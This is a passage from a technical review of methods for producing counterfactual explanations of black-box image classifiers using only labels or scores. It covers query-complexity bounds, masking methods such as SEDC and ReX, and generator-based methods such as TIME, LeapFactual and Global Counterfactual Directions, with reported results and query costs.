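- f is the model, which returns only 0 or 1, and x* is the input to explain.
- d is the number of features, here 100 regions.
- Δ is the smallest number of features that someone must change in x* to change the answer.
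- S is the model's sensitivity. For any given input, count the features that could each change the answer on their own. S is the largest such count over all inputs.

For monotone models, their algorithm finds a nearest counterfactual with high probability using

S^O(Δ) · log d queries,

and they prove that for any algorithm there are monotone models on which it needs at least

S^Ω(Δ) + Ω(log d) queries.

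O(Δ) means at most a constant times Δ, and Ω(Δ) means at least a constant times Δ. Brute force takes d^O(Δ) queries. The improvement is that the base is S instead of d. If d is 100, S is 10 (no input has more than 10 regions that could each change the label alone), and three replacements are necessary, that means roughly 10³ queries instead of 100³, ignoring the constants and the logarithm.

The algorithm saves queries by first finding a small set of features whose current values determine the classifier's answer, whatever values the others take. Any counterfactual must change at least one feature in that set, so the algorithm can ignore the rest for now. It changes each of these features in turn, finds a new set for each altered input, and continues until the answer changes.

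Two constructions in the proofs show why labels give so little information. In one, the answer depends on a single hidden feature. A local search, which changes one feature at a time from an input it has already tried, needs at least d/2 queries to find that feature with probability one half. A search that replaces half of the remaining candidate regions with each query would find it among 100 regions in seven queries.

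In the other construction, the answer changes only when one particular set of Δ regions out of S is replaced, or any Δ + 1 regions. Any other replacement of Δ or fewer regions returns the original answer, even if it is only one region short of the right set. An algorithm that makes q queries finds the nearest counterfactual with a probability of at most (q + 1) divided by the number of possible sets of Δ regions. For three regions out of 100, a fifty per cent chance takes at least 80,849 queries, so no method does much better than brute force on this model.

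The upper bound is hard to apply to images because it holds only for monotone models. A model is monotone if raising any feature can change the answer only from 0 to 1, whatever the other features are. Pixel brightness doesn't work this way, since brightening a pixel may make hair look grey in one portrait and erase a wrinkle in another. Replacing regions needn't be monotone either, since covering smooth skin may push the answer towards "old" and then covering a grey beard may push it back.

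The lower bound carries over because an algorithm that has to work on every classifier must also work on the monotone ones. But it describes the worst case, and real classifiers may require fewer queries. It also measures the size of a change by the number of features changed, whereas a user looking at a photograph cares about how different the two pictures look.

### A perfect gradient would still lead to the wrong image

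Even if the user made all 393,216 queries and got the exact gradient, following it in pixel space would still lead off the image manifold to an adversarial example, for the reasons given in the previous section. Seldon's documentation of the basic method warns that the change it finds may be too small for the human eye to interpret.

Van Looveren and Klaise measured the problem on digits, using exact gradients. For each counterfactual they compared two autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it, one trained only on digits of the new class and the other only on digits of the original class. With the plain loss, the ratio of the first network's error to the second's averaged 1.56, so the altered digits still resembled their old class more than their new one. Penalising images that a general autoencoder rebuilt badly lowered the ratio to 1.36. Guiding the search with the prototype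 alone lowered it to 1.10, and in the example they show, a 2 became a clear 0.

Restricting the search to realistic images can also reduce the number of queries. Estimating one gradient by central differences on a latent code of 512 numbers takes 1,024 queries, or less than two minutes at ten queries a second.

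## Masking parts of the image: ReX and related methods

Masking, unlike searching over a latent code, doesn't require a generator. The user hides part of the photograph, usually under a flat colour, and checks whether the class changes. Dividing the photograph into a few dozen regions, each either visible or hidden, reduces the search from 196,608 variables to a few dozen. Hiding a whole region also changes the image enough that even a service that returns only labels will often return a different one.

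### Removing segments until the class changes: SEDC

In *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, Vermeire and Martens (2020) took a search that Martens had helped design for text documents and adapted it to images. Their method, SEDC (Search for EviDence Counterfactual), looks for a set of image segments whose removal changes the predicted class. The set should be irreducible, meaning that removing only some of its segments leaves the class unchanged.

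A segmentation algorithm first groups neighbouring pixels that look alike. SEDC then hides each segment on its own. If this never changes the class, SEDC takes the segment that lowered the class's score most and hides it together with each of the others in turn. It keeps expanding the combination that has lowered the score most so far until the class changes.

In one example, the classifier labels a photograph "chihuahua". The photograph has 37 segments, and SEDC hides a segment by filling it with the photograph's average colour. After SEDC hides two segments near the nose, the label becomes "French bulldog". Finding this pair takes at least 73 queries, 37 for single segments and 36 for pairs, whereas trying every segment and every pair could take 703. Finding a set of five segments would take at least 175 queries.

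The shortcut can leave unnecessary segments in the set. Vermeire and Martens checked the sets SEDC found for 100 photographs of cats. In two photographs, a smaller subset also changed the class. Another two had too many subsets to check in the time allowed. They tested only subsets of what SEDC had found, so a smaller set elsewhere in the picture could still exist.

A variant called SEDC-T lets the user choose the new class. Vermeire and Martens ran it on 2,121 misclassified photographs, with the correct class as the target and a limit of 15 seconds per photograph, and it reached the target in 86% of them. Many of the failures were photographs of a computer mouse on a desk, which the classifier had labelled "desk" or "desktop computer". In one of these, hiding everything except the mouse didn't produce the label "mouse". Hiding parts of a picture can only remove evidence, so it can't produce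 the target class if the picture contains too little evidence for that class.

Both versions need class scores to choose which segment to keep hidden.

### Ranking pixels by responsibility: ReX

ReX needs only the winning label. Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, describe it as a search for a small set of pixels that is enough for the original class when everything else is hidden. It doesn't depend on a segmentation algorithm, and works as follows:

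1. Cut the image into four rectangles at random, and query the classifier on every combination of visible and hidden parts. Leaving out the untouched image and the fully hidden one, that makes 14 queries.
2. Give each part a score, called its responsibility, based on which combinations kept the original class.
3. Cut the responsible parts into four again and repeat, until a part has fewer than 10 pixels or all four parts have the same responsibility.
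4. Start again from a new random cut, 20 times by default, and average the results into a map of responsibility for each pixel.
5. Start from a fully hidden image and reveal pixels in order of responsibility until the original class returns.

Responsibility comes from the theory of actual causality, which deals with what it means for one particular event to have caused another. To find a part's responsibility, take the smallest combination that keeps the class, includes that part and has no superfluous members. The responsibility is 1 divided by the number of parts in that combination, or 0 if there is no such combination. (The paper's pseudocode counts hidden parts instead, but its worked case follows this definition.)

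Suppose the classifier still calls the face from the earlier sections "young" when only the top left part is visible, and also when only the two right-hand parts are visible. Any other combination of visible parts is labeled "young" only if it includes the top left part or both right-hand parts.

| Part | Smallest combination that needs it | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| Top left | Top left alone | 1 |
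| Top right | Top right and bottom right | 0.5 |
| Bottom right | Top right and bottom right | 0.5 |
| Bottom left | None | 0 |

ReX would next cut up the top left part and test the pieces with the rest of the face hidden. It can't do this with either right-hand part alone, because hiding the other would already change the class. To refine a pair, it keeps one part visible while it cuts up the other, and then swaps them. By default, ReX follows only the smallest combination that keeps the class, so it would ignore the pair in this round. It might find the pair with a different random cut.

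Repeating the process also protects against cuts that happen to split the evidence. If the evidence is in the middle of the image, all four quarters may be equally responsible, and the result doesn't show where to look.

Chockler and colleagues prove that finding an exact answer is intractable, which is why ReX approximates. They put the number of calls to the classifier at

O(2ˢ · n · N)

where s is the number of parts in each cut, n is the number of pixels and N is the number of starting cuts. With s = 4, N = 20 and a 256 by 256 photograph, the product is about 21 million.

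That worst case assumes that ReX refines every part down to single pixels. If each round instead keeps one part with about a quarter of the area, seven rounds are enough, and twenty starting cuts take about 2,000 queries. Revealing 4% of the pixels one at a time adds about 2,600. The total of about 4,600 queries takes less than eight minutes at ten queries a second, and is about 1% of the number that central differences need for a single gradient.

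For a ResNet-50 classifier on ImageNet photographs, the sets that Chockler and colleagues found covered 3.3% of the image on average. They extracted sets the same way from Grad-CAM's heatmaps, which require gradient access, and these covered 4.9%. ReX is designed to find small sets, so this comparison somewhat favours it, but the result suggests that queries can replace the gradient for locating the evidence. The sets were much larger for a vision transformer, a different type of network, at 16.9% of the image.

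### Sufficient, necessary and complete sets

An image may contain several sets of pixels that are each enough for the same class. Chockler, Kelly and Kroening (2023), in *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers*, show a photograph of a tennis player that a ResNet-50 labels "racket". Two separate pieces of the racket are each enough for that label, and a piece of the player's shorts is also enough, with slightly higher confidence. Hiding one of these pieces may therefore not change the label.

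Kelly and Chockler (2025), in *Sufficient, Necessary and Complete Causal Explanations in Image Classification*, distinguish these kinds of pixel set:

- A sufficient set keeps the original class when it is the only visible part of the image.
- A necessary set, which they also call contrastive, changes the class when it is the only hidden part.
- A complete set does both.

In each case the set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller set inside it would do. SEDC looks for necessary sets made of whole segments, while ReX's basic procedure finds approximately sufficient sets. To find a complete set, Kelly and Chockler go down ReX's ranking and query two images at each step, one that shows only the pixels reached so far and one that hides only those pixels.

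Kelly and Chockler show that revealing more of the original image can lose the original class. In a photograph of a ladybug, a small set of pixels was enough for the label "ladybug", but revealing a few more changed the label to "eft", a young newt. The algorithm by Blanc and colleagues assumes that such non-monotone behaviour does not occur.

Necessary and complete sets come closest to a counterfactual image, because hiding them produces a picture with a new label, but the user can't choose that label. When Kelly and Chockler hid the complete set, the classifier relabelled the ladybug as a leaf beetle, a washbasin as a toilet seat, and one species of monkey as another. It had wrongly labelled another picture "ox", and changed that label to "moped".

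These sets can also be large. ReX's sufficient sets averaged about 4% of the image across three classifiers, but complete sets that also reproduced the classifier's original confidence took up about 53%, so hiding one is hardly a minimal edit.

### The answer depends on the fill

A mask can't remove pixels, so it has to replace them with something. Vermeire and Martens point out that filling with black changes little in a picture that is already mostly black. They expect blurring to work when the classifier relies on fine detail, and averaging when it relies on shapes and edges. In the chihuahua photograph, random pixels and blurring also identified the nose, so the choice of fill made little difference there.

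The choice of fill can make a large difference elsewhere. In *Activation-Deactivation*, Chanchal, Kelly and Chockler (2025) computed sufficient sets for a photograph of an ibex using several fills. The classifier labelled every resulting image "ibex", but none of the sets included any part of the animal. They got the same result with a photograph of a platypus. Across three classifiers and three datasets, no fill was consistently best for any one classifier or dataset.

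ReX's own research group reported these failures and acknowledges the reason for them. Kelly, Chanchal and Blake (2025) write in *I Am Big, You Are Little; I Am Right, You Are Wrong* that "virtually every mutant" ReX creates lies outside the distribution of images the classifier learned from. They are somewhat reassured that classifiers still label such images sensibly and that ReX's sets almost always overlap the object a person would outline, but the ibex example shows that this isn't guaranteed.

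By default, ReX sets masked pixels to 0 after the classifier's preprocessing, so the fill colour isn't necessarily black. Someone who sends pictures to a commercial service usually doesn't know the preprocessing and has to guess which colour would have the same effect.

A counterfactual can mislead if the fill itself changes the class. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they blacked out patches away from the tumour, the label changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. A user who took the hidden patches as the explanation would conclude that healthy tissue had caused the "tumor" label.

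One of two proposed remedies, from Chanchal and colleagues, switches off the parts of the network that process the hidden pixels, so no fill is needed. The pixel sets it found more often kept their class when placed on other backgrounds, but the method requires access to the network's internals and works only for convolutional networks.

Sridhar and colleagues' method needs only the classifier's scores. They collect the scores z for many randomly masked images and fit a correction, Wz + b, that best recovers the labels of the unmasked originals. For two classes, this means fitting six numbers. In their tests on brain scans, the correction improved the rankings of two standard heatmap methods. It is less useful for a counterfactual, because the label that changes is the corrected classifier's, and the provider's actual classifier may label the masked image differently.

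### Borrowing regions from another image

Like a heatmap, a mask shows what mattered for the current class but not what the other class would look like, even with a perfect fill. The chihuahua with two flat patches over its nose doesn't show a bulldog's nose, so Vermeire and Martens had to put a photograph of a real French bulldog beside it to make sense of the result.

Goyal, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Counterfactual Visual Explanations*, replace regions of the image with regions from a second image that the classifier already assigns to the other class. They swap one region at a time, choosing the swap that most increases the other class's probability, until the predicted class changes. In one example, the explanation marks the beak in both photographs as the region that distinguishes a crested auklet from a red-faced cormorant.

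Goyal and colleagues make their swaps inside the network. They split it into a part that turns the image into a grid of features and a part that turns the grid into a class, and they replace cells of one image's grid with cells of another's. This requires reading and editing the classifier's internal activations, and a faster version of the search also requires gradients, so the method can't be used with queries alone. They made the combined pictures in the paper afterwards by pasting pixels, as illustrations, and some look poor because the birds' poses don't match, including one where a bird has another bird's legs in place of its head.

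A user who can only query the classifier could swap squares of pixels instead. Goyal and colleagues used a 7 by 7 grid for birds, which gives 49 × 49 = 2,401 possible first swaps. Testing them all would take four minutes at ten queries a second. They needed 7.4 swaps on average when they chose the other species at random, which would take about half an hour if pixel swaps worked equally well. But the resulting pictures would have visible seams, which again would make them unlike anything in the classifier's training data.

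### Counterfactual scans without a generator

Masks are an especially poor fit for a scan that a classifier has labelled "no tumour", because there is no tumour to hide. In September 2026, Kelly and colleagues proposed a way to add evidence instead, using ReX and a collection of scans that the classifier labels as diseased. They first run ReX on every scan in the collection. For a new scan with a negative label, the method then

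- finds the diseased scan with the smallest pixel distance from it, and lists the distinct pixel values in that scan's ReX set;
- places a small rectangle on the new scan, at the centre of the ReX set or wherever a clinician chooses;
- moves each pixel in the rectangle a step towards the nearest value on the list, queries the classifier, and takes larger steps until the label changes or the image is too far from the original;
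- tries a larger rectangle if that fails, and smooths the outline once it succeeds.

The number of queries for one scan is at most about the number of rectangles times the number of values, so ten rectangles and 200 values would need up to 2,000. Preparing the collection takes more queries. Running ReX on a thousand scans would take 4.6 million, at the rough rate of 4,600 per image estimated above. The search uses only labels, but the user also needs the scans, which Kelly and colleagues took from the classifiers' training data.

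They tested the method on 560 brain MRI images and 277 photographs of skin lesions, all of which existing classifiers had labelled negative. They compared it with GANterfactual, which uses an older type of generator called a generative adversarial network (GAN), and MoPaDi, which uses a diffusion model. They also tried simply pasting the diseased scan's ReX set onto the new image. An image counted as a success only if its label changed and it stayed within a set distance of the original.

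The version that used complete sets did best at short distances. It succeeded on 85% of the brain scans within an LPIPS distance of 0.25, and on 67% of the skin images within 0.48. At larger distances on the skin images, the two generators and simple pasting of complete sets succeeded more often, but they often replaced the whole lesion or produced what looked like a different sample. Kelly and colleagues trained both generators with default settings, on what remained of 3,929 brain images and 1,250 skin images after setting aside test data. A better-tuned generator trained on more data might have stayed closer to the originals.

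The comparison also gives some support to their complaint that using a generator explains one black box with another, so that nobody can tell whether a change comes from the classifier, the generator or a flaw in the search. The GAN's counterfactuals were much more alike than the original scans, which suggests that it had learned one change and applied it to every patient. Such an image gives little information about which changes to a particular patient's scan would alter this classifier's output. Properly separating the classifier's influence from the generator's takes dedicated tests, which a later section covers.

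The images are still unrealistic without the generator, however. The method copies pixel values from a diseased scan but not their arrangement, so it doesn't reproduce a tumour's shape or texture. The result is a rectangle of altered brightness, which the classifier may never have encountered in training. The values come from ReX, so they also depend on the fill that ReX used.

Kelly and colleagues checked that distances between pairs of images stayed about the same after editing, as they did for all the ReX-based methods. This is weak evidence of realism, because a small local edit hardly changes those distances whether or not it looks natural.

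Kelly and colleagues intend the method for audits, where realism matters less. That is a good reason to use it for finding faults, but the images it produces are close to adversarial examples, except that the edit is visible and confined to one place. Kelly and colleagues leave the question of whether clinicians find the images useful to future work. Applied to the young face, the method would shift a rectangle of skin towards pixel values from an old person's photograph. The label might well change to "old", but the user would see a discoloured patch instead of grey hair or wrinkles.

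## Training a generator on the classifier's answers: TIME

A method needs a generator to draw wrinkles or grey hair instead of a discoloured patch, and it needs a way to tie that generator to what this particular classifier treats as "old". TIME (Text-to-Image Models for Counterfactual Explanations) uses the classifier's labels to do this. Jeanneret and colleagues, who also built DiME and ACE, sort a large collection of photographs by predicted class. They then teach a new "word" for each class to Stable Diffusion, an existing diffusion model that makes images from text prompts.

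### How TIME makes a counterfactual

Stable Diffusion turns each word of a prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that steers the denoising. A technique called textual inversion adds a word to this vocabulary. It leaves the diffusion model as it is and adjusts only the new word's embedding, so as to minimise

‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, C)‖²

Here ε is the random noise mixed into a training image, x_t is the noisy image at step t, C is a prompt containing the new word, and ε_θ is the network's estimate of the noise. Training sets the embedding to the values that best help the network recover the images in the pile.

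TIME uses this technique twice and then edits the user's photograph:

1. Learn a context embedding from all the images. It captures what they have in common, such as a face in the centre of the frame.
2. Query the classifier once for each image. For each class, learn another embedding from the images that received that label, with a prompt that contains both the context word and the class word.
3. Turn the user's photograph into noise under the prompt for its current class, stopping at step τ of 50 so that the coarse structure survives.
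4. Remove the noise again under the prompt for the target class.
5. Query the classifier on the result. If the label is still wrong, return to step 3 with a higher τ or stronger guidance.

DDIM inversion recovers a photograph only approximately, so step 3 uses a variant called EDICT. It keeps two copies of the noisy image and updates each one with the noise estimate for the other, so every step can be reversed exactly. If the prompt stayed the same, EDICT would return the original photograph, so any change in the picture must come from the new prompt.

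All of this works with labels alone. Sobieski and Biecek used 20,000 photographs when they retrained TIME. Sorting that many takes 33 minutes at ten queries a second and costs $20 at $0.001 per image. After that, each explanation needs one query for the original photograph and one for each attempt. Jeanneret and colleagues allow four attempts for smiles, so an explanation takes at most five queries.

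The user still needs the photographs. Sobieski and Biecek regard access to the classifier's training images as a central assumption of the method, and a customer of a commercial service won't have them. Nothing in the procedure prevents the user from substituting other photographs of the same kind, but the embeddings would then reflect whatever those photographs contain.

*UNBOX* needs no dataset. It uses a language model to refine a written description until images generated from it score highly for a class. This method requires class probabilities, and it describes the class in general instead of editing the user's photograph.

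### The guidance formula

When Jeanneret and colleagues first tried the method with ordinary guidance, many images hardly changed. Ordinary guidance exaggerates the effect of a prompt by comparing it with an empty prompt, ∅:

(1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, t, C) − w · ε_θ(x_t, t, ∅)

The number w sets the strength. TIME replaces the empty prompt with the prompt for the class that the image should leave. While it removes noise, the guided estimate is

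(1 + w) · ε_θ(x_t, t, C_target) − w · ε_θ(x_t, t, C_source)

The formula exaggerates any difference between the noise estimates for the two prompts, and returns the estimate unchanged where they agree. For example, if w is 4 and the estimate for one value in the image is 0.30 under "old" and 0.28 under "young", the guided estimate is 5 × 0.30 − 4 × 0.28 = 0.38. This is 0.10 away from the "young" estimate, whereas the plain "old" estimate is only 0.02 away.

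During inversion the two prompts swap places, so the calculation for the same value becomes 5 × 0.28 − 4 × 0.30 = 0.20. The edit comes from the gap between the two passes, which is now 0.18, nine times the original difference of 0.02. In general, for the same noisy image, swapping the prompts multiplies the original difference by 1 + 2w, whereas ordinary guidance would multiply it by 1 + w.

These formulas don't use the classifier. The diffusion model adapts the change to each face because its noise estimates depend on the image. The classifier only accepts or rejects the finished image. DiME, by contrast, computes a new classifier gradient at every step.

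### More flips, less similarity

Raising either τ or w changes more labels and more of the picture. Jeanneret and colleagues measured this on 1,000 faces from CelebA-HQ, with smiling as the class. Each table cell gives the flip rate, followed by the face similarity. Face similarity compares the features a face-recognition network extracts from the original and the counterfactual, and equals 1 when they match perfectly.

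| Inversion steps (τ) | w = 3 | w = 4 | w = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 30.1%, 0.896 | 41.0%, 0.857 | 50.1%, 0.823 |
| 30 | 62.1%, 0.815 | 74.0%, 0.771 | 80.8%, 0.730 |
| 35 | 87.1%, 0.723 | 92.9%, 0.673 | 95.0%, 0.631 |

The weakest setting leaves most labels unchanged, while the strongest flips nearly all of them but makes the person much harder to recognise. TIME therefore starts each face at a weak setting and moves to a stronger one only if the label doesn't flip. This brought the flip rate on the test set to 97.1% for smiling and 89.9% for age.

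If an attempt fails, raising τ first seems better than raising w first, based on the results of Jeanneret and colleagues, although they recommend the reverse. Raising τ from 25 to 30 steps at w = 3 increases the flip rate by 32 percentage points and lowers similarity by 0.081. Raising w from 3 to 5 at 25 steps lowers similarity almost as much, by 0.073, but increases the flip rate by only 20 points. The extra steps take more time, however.

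They also removed parts of the method one at a time, with τ at 35 and w at 4. The full method, which uses several embeddings for the context and for each class, flipped the classifier's answer for 92.9% of faces.

| Version | Flip rate | Face similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 92.9% | 0.673 |
| One embedding instead of several | 88.1% | 0.718 |
| Ordinary guidance | 75.9% | 0.775 |
| Generic description instead of a learned context | 73.9% | 0.748 |

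Every removal lowered the flip rate and raised the similarity. With 30 steps, the full method flips 74.0% of faces at a similarity of 0.771, almost exactly what ordinary guidance achieves with 35 steps. The negative term therefore seems to save steps without making the edits more precise, and Jeanneret and colleagues present it as a way to improve efficiency.

TIME takes 45 seconds and 98 trillion arithmetic operations to produce one counterfactual at τ = 35, compared with 62 seconds and 279 trillion for ACE and 163 seconds and 1,004 trillion for DiME. The figures for TIME appear to cover a single attempt. A face that goes through all four settings for smiling needs 125 steps in each direction instead of 35, which would take about 160 seconds if the time grows in proportion. Training TIME takes hours because only the embeddings change, while DiME and ACE depend on diffusion models that take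 days to train.

### Driving scenes

TIME did much worse on BDD100K, a collection of driving scenes, with a classifier that decides whether a car should stop or move forward. It flipped the classifier's decision on 81.8% of the images, and the similarity between original and counterfactual was 0.765, measured with a general-purpose image network instead of a face-recognition one. ACE flipped 99.9% with a similarity of 0.997. Repainting gives ACE an advantage on similarity, but DiME, which doesn't repaint, still flipped 90.5% with a similarity of 0.946.

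Jeanneret and colleagues report that TIME altered most of each scene. They attribute this to the task, since the decision to stop can depend on large objects or on several things at once. They suspect that such scenes need specialised methods, such as a generator that works object by object. The design of TIME probably contributes too. Its prompt for "stop" has to cover red lights, pedestrians and cars ahead, and the prompt acts on the whole image. A gradient would show which of these matters in a given scene.

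They still found useful hints in the results. In one scene, TIME removed the red lights and added motion blur, and the answer changed from "stop" to "forward". In others, it put objects in front of the car, and the answer changed to "stop". ACE mostly made small changes, such as recolouring lights, which they consider accurate but too limited to reveal much else. But someone checking a single decision can interpret one altered light in an otherwise identical street much more easily than a redrawn street.

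### Features that accompany a class but don't affect it

The main objection to TIME is that its class embeddings can include features the classifier does not use. Training rewards anything that helps to reconstruct the images labelled "old", so if people in those images often wear glasses, the embedding will include glasses.

In a hypothetical example, two classifiers label a collection of 10,000 faces. Classifier A labels a face "old" when it has wrinkles, and classifier B does so when it has wrinkles or glasses.

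| Type of face | Number in the collection | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No wrinkles, no glasses | 6,000 | young | young |
| Wrinkles, no glasses | 2,500 | old | old |
| Wrinkles and glasses | 1,500 | old | old |
| Glasses, no wrinkles | 0 | young | old |

The two classifiers assign the same label to every photograph in the collection, so with the same random choices during training, TIME would learn the same embeddings and make the same edits for both. Glasses appear on 37.5% of the "old" faces and on none of the "young" ones, so TIME may well add both wrinkles and glasses to a young face. Both classifiers label that picture "old". A user who concludes that glasses matter is right only about B. Adding only the glasses to the original photograph and querying the classifier again would show whether they matter, but TIME never tests the parts of an edit separately.

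A weaker correlation can also cause trouble, and real classifiers show the same pattern. *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment* (Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari, 2023) studied classifiers for 40 facial attributes. It used gradients to make counterfactuals for one classifier, showed these images to the others, and measured how far their scores moved relative to the first classifier's. "Male" and "big nose" were strongly correlated, both in the training labels and in the classifiers' predictions. Yet the counterfactuals for one hardly affected the other, which suggests that the classifiers don't use the correlation. An embedding learned from faces classified as male would probably still include large noses.

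TIME could also make the opposite error. Cohen and colleagues found that "pointy nose" and "smiling" were only weakly correlated in the labels and predictions, yet counterfactuals for one strongly affected the other. TIME would probably miss this link, because smiles are hardly more common among faces classified as pointy-nosed than among other faces. Cohen and colleagues' results depend on their own generator, which they acknowledge may be unable to change some features a classifier uses.

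A counterfactual that changes a feature the classifier doesn't use can mislead an auditor. According to *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026), a classifier may have learned a shortcut if the altered feature has no causal connection to the class. With TIME, an auditor who followed that rule would wrongly conclude that classifier A relies on glasses. Bender and colleagues prefer a poor-quality image that shows the features a classifier uses to a high-quality one that doesn't.

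Jeanneret and colleagues argue for TIME largely on practical grounds. Like other query-only methods, it works on any classifier, but it also generates an explanation without optimisation and fits on one small graphics card. They also find its edits more realistic than those of DiME, which sometimes adds strange noise, and ACE, which blurs the areas it changes. These are real advantages for a user who has only labels and would otherwise have to rely on masks.

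The TIME paper also distinguishes its method from those that use text-to-image models to look for biases in datasets. According to the paper, those methods reveal how classifiers in general fail on unusual pictures, such as a dog wearing glasses, and not what a particular classifier has learned. TIME does use the particular classifier's labels, but they only make a difference on photographs that another classifier would have labelled differently. If two classifiers agree on 95% of a collection, TIME learns their embeddings from nearly the same groups of images.

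### Checking the label along the way: LeapFactual

*LeapFactual* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) also takes an image out of its current class and moves it into another, but it queries the classifier repeatedly during the process. It needs only the predicted label from the classifier, so a person could fill that role. It also needs a generator that can convert an image into a latent code and back.

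For faces, they drew 20,000 images from StyleGAN3, a ready-made face generator, and had the classifier label them, so the user needs no collection of photographs. However, their tests on faces also started from generated images. To explain a real photograph, the user would first have to find a latent code that reproduces it.

The classifier's answers enter through a flow model, a network that learns how to move random points until they become latent codes. Each training example combines a random point z₀, the latent code z₁ of an image, and the label c that the classifier gave that image. The network v sees a point on the straight line between the two,

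z = (1 − t) · z₀ + t · z₁, with t between 0 and 1,

and learns to predict the direction of travel by minimising

‖v(t, z, c) − (z₁ − z₀)‖²

Following v forwards from t = 0 turns a random point into the code of an image with label c. Following it backwards from t = 1 removes the information connected with that label and keeps the rest, such as the handwriting style of a digit.

To explain a photograph, LeapFactual moves the photograph's code backwards under the current label and then forwards under the target label, a pair of moves that Cao and colleagues call a leap. A full-length leap would replace everything connected with the class, so they shorten the moves, query the classifier on the new image and repeat. Once the label matches the target, the two moves use the same label and cancel out, so the image stops changing. The faces took about ten leaps and therefore about eleven queries.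 A ten-class set of galaxy images took 250 leaps.

On handwritten digits, LeapFactual reached the target label in 98.7% of cases. A gradient search through the same generator reached it in 82.8% and distorted the digits more, partly because the gradient often shrank before the search reached the new class. This search was far simpler than DiME or ACE, so the result doesn't show that labels are generally better than gradients.

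For faces, Cao and colleagues used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, in place of a human judge choosing between "face" and "smiling face". Five leaps changed 70.6% of the answers as intended, and twenty leaps changed 99.3%. The LPIPS distance from the original rose from 0.149 to 0.180, while two randomly paired faces were 0.555 apart. Training the flow model took 22 hours on one graphics processor, and a new classifier would need a new flow model.

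Cao and colleagues also offer a "reliable" version, which continues past the point where the label changes. Its extra leaps go slightly further forwards than backwards, so each one adds more of the target class. They tested it on a galaxy classifier trained with only 20% of the available data. A stronger classifier, trained on all the data, assigned the new label to 47% of the ordinary counterfactuals and 82% of the reliable ones. Adding the reliable images to the weaker classifier's training data raised its accuracy from 81.1% to 82.4%, while adding the ordinary ones lowered it to 79.7%.

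The reliable images are better examples of galaxies but not necessarily better explanations. Someone auditing the weaker classifier would want to see the ordinary counterfactuals that the stronger one rejected, because they show where the weaker classifier's decision boundary is probably wrong.

The objection about glasses also applies to LeapFactual. The random points have the same distribution for every class, so a perfect backward move has to remove every feature that differs between the classes, including those the classifier ignores. The forward move then adds the target class's version of each feature. Short leaps limit how much is added before the label changes, but they can still change the glasses along with the wrinkles.

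### Learning from edited images

An older approach deals with part of this problem by querying the classifier on edited images during training. In *Model-agnostic and Scalable Counterfactual Explanations via Reinforcement Learning*, Samoilescu, Van Looveren and Klaise (2021) trained a generator by trial and error. One network, the actor, takes an image's latent code, its current label and a target label, and proposes a new code. A decoder turns the new code into an image, which the classifier then labels. The reward is 1 if that label matches the target and 0 otherwise.

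A reward of 0 doesn't indicate how to improve the proposal. A second network, the critic, therefore learns to predict the reward from the proposed code, and the actor follows the critic's gradient instead of the classifier's. Training also penalizes the actor for changing the image. If adding glasses doesn't raise the reward, it only increases the penalty, so training should remove glasses from the edits for classifier A. This fails if the latent code can't represent wrinkles without glasses.

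Chen, Silvestri and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning for the same purpose in *ReLAX*, but tested it on tabular data instead of images.

This training takes far more queries than sorting a collection once. Samoilescu and colleagues ran 100,000 iterations for CelebA. With their usual batches of 128 images, that comes to 12.8 million queries on edited faces, or about 15 days at ten queries a second. After training, explaining a new face takes a single pass through the networks. For images, the researchers showed samples but reported no flip rates. They said the autoencoder, which compressed each face into 128 numbers, limited the quality of the pictures.

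## Fitting a surrogate in a compressed image space: Global Counterfactual Directions

TIME needs thousands of photographs, and a generator that learns by trial and error needs millions of queries. Sobieski and Biecek need only one photograph and a few thousand queries. They query the classifier on many variants of the photograph and fit a small network, the surrogate, to its outputs. The user can differentiate the surrogate in place of the classifier. The surrogate's gradient gives a direction of change, and moving other photographs in the same direction flips the classifier's prediction for nearly all of them.

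The variants come from the generator described in the first section, a diffusion autoencoder. Its encoder turns a face into a latent code of 512 numbers, and its diffusion model rebuilds the face from that code and a noise pattern. The surrogate takes only the code as input.

### From one photograph to a direction

The first five steps happen once per classifier, and the last one once per explanation:

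1. Encode a source photograph as a latent code z, and use DDIM inversion to find its noise pattern, which then stays fixed.
2. Add a random shift of length at most 4 to z and decode the result into an image. Repeat this thousands of times.
3. Query the classifier for the score of each variant, and compute the variant's LPIPS distance from the source photograph.
4. Train the surrogate to predict both numbers from the code. It is a plain network of five layers, with 512, 256, 128, 64 and 2 units.
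5. Compute the gradient of the predicted score plus λ times the predicted distance. Scaled to length 1, this gradient is the g-direction, and moving the code against it should lower the total.
6. For any photograph to be explained, decode 128 images at evenly spaced distances of up to 3 along this line, query the classifier on each, and keep the one with the lowest total.

Sobieski and Biecek generated 28,672 variants to find out how many are needed to fit the surrogate. The results stopped improving at about 8,192, and 1,024 were nearly enough. At ten queries a second and $0.001 each, 8,192 queries take about 14 minutes and cost about $8. It makes sense that so few variants are enough, because the code has only 512 numbers.

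Each explanation takes 128 queries, so the total grows faster than TIME's. Explaining 1,000 faces would take about 136,000 queries, or nearly four hours, while TIME would need at most 25,000, including 20,000 to sort its collection. Global Counterfactual Directions needs fewer queries than TIME only below about 100 faces. It also takes a lot of computing. Decoding one image takes 250 passes through the diffusion model, so the 128 images for one explanation take 32,000 passes, compared with about 500 for ACE.

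Most of these queries seem avoidable. Sobieski and Biecek found that the classifier's score falls smoothly along the direction, so a binary search could find the point where the class changes with seven queries instead of 128. The search would need only the classifier's labels.

The last step has to query the classifier itself rather than the surrogate. In 512 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so almost every variant is nearly 4 away from the source. But each shift is spread over all 512 dimensions, so it moves the code only about 0.18 along any particular direction. The final search moves up to 3 along a single direction, about 17 times as far. The surrogate can indicate which direction to search, but it was fitted without any data that far along it.

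### Why one direction works for a whole dataset

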